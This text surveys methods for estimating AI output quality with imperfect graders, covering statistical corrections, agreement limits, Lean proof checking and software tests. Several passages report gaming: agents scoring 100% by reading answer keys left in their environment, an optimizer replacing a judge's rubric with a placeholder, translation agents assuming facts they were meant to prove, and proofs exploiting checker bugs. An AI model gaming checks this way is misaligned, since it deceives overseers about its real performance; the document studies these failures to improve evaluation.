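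Lee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and derive the condition under which their method beats human labels alone. The condition implies that a grader equally good at recognising supported and unsupported claims must be right about 93% of the time when the true rate is 90%, and about 98% of the time when the true rate is 98%. They tested seven models on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous chatbots' answers, and none met the condition. Stronger models came closer, and on an easier benchmark even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it.

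The correction sometimes fails outright on real data. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and used one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check whether each recommended item was in the catalogue. His 201 human labels included only three films that were not in the catalogue. When he applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the film results, the estimated rate of invented titles was negative for three of the four models.

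A developer can add unsupported claims to the calibration set by planting errors or collecting known failures. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works, because sensitivity is measured only on supported claims and specificity only on unsupported ones, so neither depends on the mix. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the proportion of supported claims differs between the calibration set and the outputs under test. But if planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones, the measured specificity will be too high.

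### Prediction-powered inference

A second method avoids estimating the specificity separately. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels. It takes the grader's average over all the claims and subtracts the amount by which the grader overcounted on the labelled ones:

estimate = (share of all claims accepted by the grader) − (grader's share − people's share on the labelled claims)

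In the example, people accept 270 of the 300 labelled claims. The grader accepts 265 of those and 12 of the 30 unsupported ones, for a total of 277. It therefore overcounts by seven claims, or 2.3 percentage points. Subtracting this from the raw score of 92% gives 89.7%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Their formula puts the margin in the example at 2.8 points instead of 4.2. A refinement called PPI++ weights the grader's verdicts by how informative they are, which reduces the margin to 2.6 points. People would have to label about 510 claims to get the same precision without a grader.

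Prediction-powered inference works with a grader of any quality, although a poor one adds little. The labelled claims must be a representative sample. If a developer fills the calibration set with known failures, the grader's overcount on that set will differ from its overcount on ordinary output, and Lee and colleagues show that this biases the estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most applications also assume that people choose what to label without looking at earlier results. So prediction-powered inference is better suited to a random sample of labelled claims, and Rogan–Gladen to a set enriched with errors.

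When labels are very scarce, it can help to rule out implausible error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the labelled sample to set a plausible range for each of the grader's error rates, then find the true rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. The method still needs labels, and it accepts some bias to reduce random variation. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with simpler methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped outputs by how confident the grader was.

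### What an agreement rate guarantees

Vendors more often publish an agreement rate than a sensitivity and a specificity. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove how little that figure guarantees. If a grader agrees with the reference labels on a share r of cases, its score can be wrong by as much as 1 − r in either direction. The error is largest when all the mistakes are of the same kind. (The full upward error is possible only if the true rate is at most r, and the full downward error only if the true rate is at least 1 − r.)

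If the agreement rate is 95% and the true rate is 90%, the raw score could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. One system might gain five points from the grader's mistakes and another might lose five, so a ranking is certain only for systems more than ten points apart. The best systems often differ by a point or two, and guaranteeing their ranking this way would require an agreement rate above 99% for every system.

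The higher the score, the more room there is for wrongly accepted claims and the less there is for wrongly rejected ones. Suppose a vendor reports that a text is 98% faithful and that the grader agrees with experts on 95% of the same claims. The grader rejected only 2% of the claims, so at most 2% can be supported claims that it wrongly rejected. The other disagreements, at least 3% of the claims, must be unsupported claims that it accepted. By the vendor's own figures, the true rate is therefore between 93% and 97%, below the reported 98%.

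A grader that provides no information can still have a good agreement rate. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any rate from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. For example, a program that accepted 90% of claims at random would give exactly the right score to a system with a true rate of 90%, and would agree with the labellers 82% of the time.

Rankings can fail more systematically when a weaker model grades stronger ones. Dorner and colleagues consider classifiers that choose between two answers, and use one to grade others that are right on every question it gets right and on some it gets wrong. The grader marks each of those extra correct answers as a mistake, so the best classifier gets the lowest score and the ranking is exactly reversed. Real models do not fit this pattern exactly, but when they had Llama 3 70B grade the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test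 of general knowledge, the ranking changed considerably even though the grader answered 79% of the questions correctly.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues' main result concerns how many human labels a grader can save. They assume yes-or-no scores, random sampling and a method that is correct on average. The most that grader verdicts can then do is multiply the value of the human labels by

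1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the labels. This holds for every such method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and for an unlimited number of verdicts.

They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the grader's agreement rate is between 50% and the true rate of the system it grades. The grader can then at most double the value of the labels, so a developer with 300 labels and a million verdicts could do no better than one with 600 labels and no grader.

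The condition compares the grader's error rate with the system's. If the system's true rate is 98%, 2% of its claims are unsupported, and a grader that is wrong about more than 2% of claims makes more mistakes than the system does. A claim it rejects is then quite likely to be supported. This problem gets harder to avoid as systems improve, because a grader accurate enough for a system with 10% unsupported claims may not be accurate enough for a better system.

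When the grader is more accurate than the system, the correlation formula still gives a limit. The table applies the formula to a system with a true rate of 90%. The first three rows use error rates from the Google tests of whole responses, so they only illustrate how such graders might perform on individual claims.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Most that 100 labels could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
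| GPT-4o, one overall verdict | 0.988 | 0.065 | 102 |
| GPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 108 |
| GPT-4o, sentence by sentence | 0.829 | 0.677 | 115 |
| Grader in the worked example | 0.98 | 0.60 | 173 |
| Better at catching errors | 0.98 | 0.90 | 362 |
| Nearly perfect | 0.99 | 0.99 | 973 |

The grader in the worked example agrees with people on about 94% of claims, which is higher than the system's true rate, but it still cannot double the value of the labels. Dorner and colleagues found similar limits in experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Their experiments used models from 2024, but the theorem applies to any grader, including human crowdworkers, that makes at least as many mistakes as the system.

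The limit applies to estimating an average, but a grader can still save a great deal of work in finding individual errors. In the worked example, it rejects 800 of 10,000 claims, and about 620 of those are unsupported. A reviewer who read only the rejected claims would find 60% of the unsupported claims by checking 8% of them all. That is a strong argument for using graders, but not for publishing their raw scores, because about 410 unsupported claims would remain among the 9,200 it accepted.

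### Is comparing a claim with a page easier than writing it?

Dorner and colleagues allow an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than doing. For example, if the grader makes a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the ceiling rises from 2 to 20. Faithfulness looks like a good candidate for this exception, because the writer of a discharge summary has to read the whole record, decide what matters and combine notes from several days, while the grader only has to compare one claim with a few passages.

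This is convincing for claims that rest on a single passage. If the summary gives a potassium level and the laboratory report contains that number, date and unit, a grader can check the claim quickly and should make very few mistakes. It is less convincing for a claim such as "the patient improved on antibiotics", which requires a judgement about several notes, or for a claim with no support, which a grader can confirm only by searching the entire record. The errors that remain in a good system's output are also likely to be plausible, and a similar model may well miss them for the same reason the writer made them.

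Google's FACTS tests do not support the exception for long documents. About 85% of the responses in Jacovi and colleagues' labelled set were acceptable, and the better of the two GPT-4o graders agreed with people on 80.5%. Its error rate of 19.5% was higher than the roughly 15% of responses that were bad, so the factor-of-two limit applied. Checking short claims against the right passage should be easier than checking whole responses against long documents. A vendor who relies on the exception can test it on a labelled sample by comparing the grader's error rate with the share of claims that people found unsupported.

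### When error rates change from one system to another

Labelling a new sample for every system is expensive, so it is tempting to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out what this does to the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the grader had sensitivity s and specificity t on the system used for calibration, but s′ and t′ on the new one, the corrected score is wrong by

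[ θ(s′ − s) + (1 − θ)(t − t′) ] / (s + t − 1)

Suppose a developer measures a grader's specificity as 0.6 on an old system that makes obvious mistakes. The new system's mistakes are subtler, and the grader catches only 40% of them. If the new system's true rate is 90%, the corrected score will be 93.4%. Collecting more verdicts or a larger calibration set from the old system would not reduce this error.

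Error rates do vary this much. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) working on websites. Three graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the only cause of the difference. In Ameur and colleagues' simulation of four agents, a correction that used one set of error rates was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 runs. When people instead labelled a random sample of each agent's attempts, the bias stayed below 0.3 points.

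Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real answers to biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Two language-model graders could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J of 0.09 and 0.18), but they did much better with Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). The raw scores put Gemma about 12 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points with one grader and 22 with the other, and the confidence intervals excluded the true difference. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 14 points.

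Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes a corrected score also publish the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, with confidence intervals, and state whether the calibration labels came from the system under test. When J is low or differs between systems, he advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a correction that gives a better number. A vendor's error rates from other customers' records are therefore a poor substitute for a labelled sample of a hospital's own summaries.

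### What more graders cannot settle

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that adding more graders cannot replace human labels without further assumptions. If nothing is known about the graders' errors, any set of verdicts, from any number of models and prompts, is compatible with every true rate from 0% to 100%.

For the proof, let P be the pattern of verdicts that the developer observes, and suppose that supported and unsupported claims both produce that pattern. If θ is the share of claims that are supported, the overall pattern is θP + (1 − θ)P, which equals P for any θ. So if ten models all accept 92% of claims, the developer can't tell from the verdicts whether the models are detecting support in the sources or accepting fluent sentences. Assuming that supported claims get at least as many favourable verdicts as unsupported ones doesn't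 help, because the numbers could still be equal.

Even modest outside evidence can limit what the true rate could be. If a developer can show that the grader's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity is at least b, a raw score of p means the true rate must lie between (p + b − 1)/b and p/a. With a raw score of 92%, a sensitivity of at least 0.95 and a specificity of at least 0.5, the true rate is between 84% and 97%. That range is wide, but it doesn't depend on assuming that different graders make unrelated mistakes.

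Under that assumption, labels are unnecessary in principle. If three graders all do better than chance and make independent mistakes, the pattern of their agreements is enough to calculate each one's error rates and the true rate. But language models' mistakes are less independent than those of Pouillet's thermometers, and some graders share an underlying model. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the label-free method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the graders' mistakes became more alike. Human labels for a random 10% of the cases kept the average error below one point.

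Graders that choose the better of two answers often prefer longer ones, so developers try to estimate that preference and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that its size cannot be determined from the comparisons. Long answers may win more often because they are better or because the grader favours length, and the comparisons are consistent with any split between the two. The estimate therefore comes from the statistician's assumption that quality and length are unrelated. In 48 sets of real comparisons, every value for the preference fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not change this.

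Xu and colleagues offer two solutions. People can label a small set of answers to check whether the correction helps, or the tester can present the same content in a short and a long version. The two versions are equal in quality by design, so any difference in the verdicts must come from length. Testers can check a faithfulness grader in the same way, by rewording a claim without changing its meaning.

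### Tests and guarantees

A buyer may care less about a system's exact score than about whether it meets a standard. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats that question as a hypothesis test. The test starts from the assumption that the system's failure rate is too high, and certifies the system only if the evidence against that assumption is strong enough. It is designed to limit the chance of certifying a substandard system to a chosen level, such as 5%, even though the grader is imperfect and its error rates are estimates.

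Suppose a hospital accepts no more than 10% unsupported claims and uses the grader from the worked example. Because the grader misses many unsupported claims, it would reject only 7.8% of the claims from a system exactly at the limit. If the hospital knew the grader's error rates exactly, it could certify a system when the grader rejected fewer than 7.4% of 10,000 claims. If it estimated them from 300 labels, Feng and colleagues' formula would lower that threshold to 5.8%, which corresponds to a system with about 6.6% unsupported claims. They call the resulting loss of power the oracle gap. A test using only the 300 labels would be easier to pass in this case, since it would certify a system if people found fewer than about 7.2% of the claims unsupported.

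This test gives the strongest kind of guarantee available for a faithfulness score, and it answers critics who say an imperfect grader can establish nothing. The guarantee covers the system's average over claims like those in the sample, so a certified system can still produce a discharge summary full of errors.

The guarantee also depends on when people stop collecting data. If a vendor keeps adding labels, recalculates the interval each time and stops when the result looks good, an ordinary 95% interval no longer has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 such processes with a check after every case, and the interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of them. A confidence sequence, which allows for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%, but its intervals are wider.

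Some guarantees cover a property other than accuracy. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes a method that measures how much a grader's scores change when a tester alters something irrelevant, such as formatting. The method then compresses the scores and adds random noise, so that such changes will rarely shift the results by more than a set amount. The guarantee holds for one fixed set of outputs and for changes whose effects are no larger than those the tester measured. Feuer and colleagues note that the "ideal judgment" in their mathematics, the one a grader would give without the unwanted bias, "is not necessarily correct". For example, a grader that accepted every claim would satisfy the guarantee because irrelevant changes would never affect its scores.

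## Outputs that a program can check exactly

Graders make mistakes, so their results need statistical correction. For some properties, a program can compute the right verdict every time. It can check, for example, whether a quotation appears word for word in a document, or whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. The program's sensitivity and specificity are both 1, so it doesn't need a labeled calibration set. But someone still has to choose the property and write it in a language the program can process. Engineers call the result a specification, and an exact check shows only that an output meets it.

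### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use, a file contains a statement and its proof. Authors usually write the proof with tactics, commands that fill in steps automatically. According to Lean's manual, the Lean Language Reference, each tactic must produce a proof in Lean's core language, and a small program called the kernel does nothing but check such proofs. A bug in a tactic therefore can't make Lean accept a false statement. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone understands it.

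In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the work took about eleven days and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The code runs to 13 million lines, far more than anyone will read, but a mathematician who knows Lean can read the theorem's statement in a moment. Others can also repeat the check. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes compiling the whole proof on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

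Formal checking also finds errors that people miss. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) reports that translating a human-written proof into Lean uncovered many errors and omissions, all of which he repaired.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows what a reader must still check when a proof assistant is used. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. There are 2ⁿ settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

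Models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a faster algorithm. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time in OpenAI's paper, leaving aside a smaller factor, as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent per switch, log log n / √log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. It eventually falls below any fixed c, which refutes the hypothesis.

OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly weaker theorem than its paper does. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the exponent in the Lean theorem contains (log log n)² instead of log log n. The exponent still shrinks to zero relative to n, so the Lean theorem also refutes the hypothesis. Both companies' Lean proofs also counted steps on a theoretical machine, while their papers gave running times for a model of an ordinary computer. In November, Carlos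 Toledo, an independent replicator, reported checks that close this gap, though some connecting steps are still in prose.

The kernel could not have detected either difference, because the paper is not part of its input. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with the printed one, and kept the formal statement short so that a reader could check it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound.

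Szeider also calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves the paper's main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input that large. The theorem settles a question about the limits of computation, but the algorithm doesn't help anyone solve 3-SAT problems faster in practice.

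### How far to trust the checker

The manual's section *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from ones that try to mislead, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. It recommends stricter checks as the risk rises:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Catches an incomplete or faulty proof of the theorem itself |
| List of axioms | Reveals gaps in earlier results and any extra assumptions |
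| Second pass over the stored proofs | Catches code that adds a theorem without the kernel checking it |
| Comparison with a trusted statement, using several kernels | Catches altered definitions and bugs that not all the kernels share |

Skipping a check can let a false proof pass. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny false proof that received check marks in the editor. The proof exploited a disagreement between the mathematical definition of a text operation and the compiled code that carries it out. One returned an empty string and the other a full sentence, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Checking the list of axioms exposes the trick, because the list shows that the proof relied on compiled code.

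The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developer's account of it. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after it was reported. They acknowledge in their release notice, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), that the bug could defeat even the strictest check in the table. An independent kernel didn't share the bug but had one of its own, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

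These failures matter if an AI system learns to search for whatever a checker will accept. But they are rare, and developers can repair them for everyone at once. Mistakes in the statement are more common, and a better kernel would not catch them.

### When translation changes the meaning

The Xena Project gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound kernel will reject any attempted proof of a false statement, so requiring a proof protects against this sort of mistake. A statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a valid proof of it.

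Even reading the statement can take a lot of work. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the so-called sporadic groups. Readers can also assume too much when a result comes with Lean code. In about 38 of 290 results that OpenAI released with such code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

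Several groups have measured how often AI systems change the meaning of mathematics when they translate it into Lean. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate 20 papers on mathematical optimization, including the proofs. Every translation compiled with no gaps in its proofs. Two experts per paper then compared a total of 494 items with the originals and judged 473 (95.7%) faithful. The other 21, which Lean had also accepted, came from seven papers, so only 65% of the papers had no detected error.

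One cause was that the agents could add assumptions to a theorem after repeatedly failing to prove it. This is legitimate if the assumptions appear elsewhere in the paper, but in one case Bai and colleagues describe, the agents assumed key facts they were supposed to prove.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested translations into Lean of 227 statements from university textbooks, without their proofs. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two language-model judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 translations as faithful. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong, or 23.8% of all the statements. Lean's error messages helped the agent get more translations to compile, but sometimes at the expense of the meaning, and the judges rejected nearly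 half of the additional ones.

Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of single-attempt translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own. A closer review classified only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations as real errors. Most of the remaining mistakes were the grader's, as one would expect from Dorner and colleagues' argument about systems that outperform their graders. The review also relied on AI, including Claude Opus 5.5, though Zhang and colleagues had first tested it against human labels.

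Developers can make part of the comparison exact. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) generate consequences that should or should not follow from the intended statement, then use Lean to test whether they follow from the translation. For example, the faulty version of Fermat's theorem implies that 0³ + 0³ does not equal 0³, but the real theorem does not imply this. On their benchmark, this method caught 89.6% of mistranslations with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. A language-model judge caught 63.3%, and Lean's basic check that a statement is well formed caught 41.2%. A language model still has to write the consequences, so it may misread the original sentence in the same way as the translator.

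*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes a different safeguard. One model translates the Lean code back into English without seeing the textbook, and another judges whether this translation and the textbook's statement imply each other.

Sometimes a statement has no single correct formal translation. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) discusses a sentence that presupposes a natural number n for which x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = 0 and y = n is always a solution. The Lean version used a smallest-member function that returns zero for an empty set, so the proof succeeded and the false presupposition disappeared. The annotation rules in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) include a "not decidable" label for cases where reasonable readings of the source lead to different verdicts, an uncertainty that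 a yes-or-no grader cannot record.

### Software tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The comparison is exact, but tests cover only some inputs, and the expected results may be too strict or too loose.

A proof can cover all the inputs that its theorem describes. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote the data-compression library zlib in Lean, passed the test suite, and then proved the code correct. The theorem is that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, at every compression level, for any file smaller than one gibibyte. No test suite could establish this by trying examples. However, a compressor and decompressor that both left every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. It guarantees that no data is lost, but not that the compressed files are smaller, which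 users also want.

Tests can also reject correct solutions, as OpenAI's 2026 audit found in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that tests whether models can fix real software bugs. This can happen when a test depends on a detail that isn't in the bug report, such as the name the original programmer gave a new function. FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. That is closer to what a software team wants, but somewhat less exact, because maintainers can disagree.

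A flawed test does more damage when a program is optimized to pass it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes production systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to raise its score. Some agents scored 100% by reading answer keys left in their environment, when their true pass rate was 68%. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable ratings, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything, and the average error against the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The software calculated the error correctly, and it chose the broken instructions because their error was lower.

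Wahi concludes that a mechanical rejection should override a language model's approval, and never the reverse. This is good advice only when every acceptable output must pass the mechanical check, as when code has to compile. Good outputs can fail other checks, as in Wahi's own work with contracts.

### Citations and quotations

Wahi's software tested whether a system had found the right passage in a contract by comparing the system's extract with the one a human reviewer had marked. It divided the number of words the two had in common by the number of words that appeared in either, and passed the extract if the result was at least 0.5. The check rejected correct extracts that left out standard wording or joined two phrases with an ellipsis.

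Suppose the reviewer marked 40 different words and the system quoted only the 18 that mattered. The overlap would be 18/40, or 0.45, and the extract would fail. If the system instead copied the whole passage but dropped the word "not", the overlap would be 39/40 and the extract would pass with the opposite meaning. Both calculations are exact, but word overlap is a poor proxy for finding the right passage.

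A search for the exact quotation would catch the missing "not". A program can also check that a cited case exists by looking it up in a legal database, which would catch the invented citations that have embarrassed lawyers in court. Both checks take little effort, and anyone can repeat them.

These two checks don't establish that the source supports the point. If a judgment says "We reject the argument that the landlord is liable for the damage," a brief could quote only "the landlord is liable for the damage" and pass both checks. A person or a language-model grader has to read the passage in context, and using a grader introduces its own errors.

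### Policies written in logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare an AI system's answers with a policy written in logic. Suppose a company gives parental leave to full-time employees with at least 12 months' service. As a rule, this becomes

eligible if and only if full_time and months ≥ 12

If a chatbot tells a full-time employee with eight months' service that she is eligible, a program can prove that the answer contradicts the rule. The program gives the same result every time and can show which condition failed. This is an advantage over a language-model judge, which might score an answer higher for its confident tone or miss one condition in a long policy.

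But employees write to chatbots in ordinary language, which has to be translated into logic before the program can apply the rule. If an employee writes that she joined "about a year ago" and works 30 hours a week, something has to decide whether she works full time and how many months to count. Errors enter during this translation. The logical step adds none, but if the translation is right for 97% of answers, up to 3% of the verdicts could still be wrong. An accuracy figure for the whole product is therefore a statistical estimate.

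Mistakes in translating the policy are different because they affect every relevant case. If the translation turned "at least 12 months" into "more than 12 months", the program would give the wrong verdict on every full-time employee with exactly a year's service. But the company translates its policy only once, so a specialist can review each rule before anyone relies on it, and a correction applies to every later answer.

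A program can't check some rules exactly until someone decides how they apply. If a parental leave policy requires employees to give "reasonable notice", the company has to decide how many weeks that means, and whether an employee whose baby arrives early should lose her leave for missing the deadline.

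## Studies that compare graders with human labels

No program can check exactly whether a patient's notes support the claim that she "improved on antibiotics", so researchers test graders of such claims against human labels. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a test of AI assistants that work with patients, doctors and medical records, eight trained annotators and GPT-5.4-mini scored the same 3,864 rubric items. The model's label matched the human label on 3,685 of them (95.4%).

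If the sample is representative and the labels are sound, a result like this justifies using the grader in place of those annotators on more material of the same kind. It doesn't show that the annotators were right, that other experts would have chosen the same labels, or that the grader will do as well on another system's output. The researchers limit their finding to the outputs they sampled, all from one model, GLM-5. The real margin of error is probably wider than the 0.66 points they report, because that figure assumes the items are independent, and the items came from only 216 sessions.

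Expert labels are also expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. Developers therefore usually have only a small random sample labeled, and the grader's agreement with people on that sample can differ substantially from its agreement on the whole dataset. To choose a more representative sample, the method has several language models score every item and measures how well the grader agrees with them overall. It then draws 20 random samples and selects the one where the grader's agreement with the models is closest to that overall level. People label only the selected sample. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by about a third. The method could still fail if the models share a mistake that people don't make.

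### Agreement corrected for chance

As Jacovi and colleagues' test of GPT-4o showed, a high agreement rate can hide a grader that catches almost no errors. Suppose people check 200 claims and mark five as unsupported. The grader also rejects five, but not the same five:

| | People: supported | People: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: supported | 190 | 5 |
| Grader: unsupported | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 190 of the 200 claims, or 95%, even though the grader missed every unsupported claim.

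In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that allows for the agreement two raters would reach by chance. It is called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate, and pₑ is the rate expected if both raters had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, both raters accept 97.5% of the claims, so pₑ is 0.975² + 0.025², or 0.951, and kappa is −0.03, slightly worse than chance. If 100 of the 200 claims had been unsupported and the grader had made five mistakes of each kind, the agreement rate would still have been 95%, but kappa would have been 0.90.

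Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two raters and to scales such as 1 to 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

Kappa becomes unstable when one label is rare. If a grader caught four of the five unsupported claims and wrongly rejected four supported ones, its kappa would be 0.60. Missing one more unsupported claim would lower it to 0.48. Rare labels also affect measured agreement between physicians. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged most of two small models' answers incorrect. Their raw agreement on those answers was high, but their chance-corrected agreement was lower because so few answers were labeled correct.

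*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided. It instead reports the raw agreement rate (pₒ), PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK is 2pₒ − 1, and AC1 assumes that little agreement arises by chance when one label dominates. In the example of 200 claims, the grader caught nothing, yet PABAK is 0.90 and AC1 is 0.95. Reporting sensitivity (97%) and specificity (0%) makes the failure clear.

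### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as graders and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The graders chose the better of two answers on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons by human experts, who could also declare a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

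On MT-Bench, the graders' raw agreement with the experts ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each grader's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement.

Chance agreement explains only part of the drop that Norman and colleagues attribute to it. With three possible verdicts, two raters would agree by chance about a third of the time, which would turn an agreement rate of 85% into a kappa of 0.78. The actual kappa was about 0.48. Ties probably account for much of the difference, because the raw rate leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties and kappa apparently includes them. If so, the graders agreed with the experts on only about two-thirds of all comparisons. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, the average drop was about 10 points. A buyer who sees an agreement rate should therefore ask whether it allows for chance and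 which cases the vendor left out.

RewardBench also shows how kappa can fail. The standard software for loading it puts the better answer first in every pair, which makes kappa zero for every grader, however good. After Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. Kappa would also be zero on a faithfulness sample in which people accepted every claim.

A grader's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench, where the better answer is partly a matter of taste, and 0.88 on JudgeBench, where answers are right or wrong. Checking a claim against a source is more like the JudgeBench task, so the MT-Bench results may understate how well graders do it.

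Norman and colleagues also found that a grader can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when they ran it repeatedly, with a reliability of 0.992. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench comparisons. They turned off or restricted the graders' reasoning where they could, so some graders may do better in ordinary use.

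### Showing the grader labelled errors

Tamber and colleagues, from Vectara and the University of Waterloo, tested how well graders judge faithfulness. They used FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each with ten summaries written by different language models. Annotators had marked the errors in the summaries and classified them as unwanted, benign (not in the article but consistent with general knowledge) or questionable. The test is deliberately hard because its creators picked articles on which earlier graders had often disagreed.

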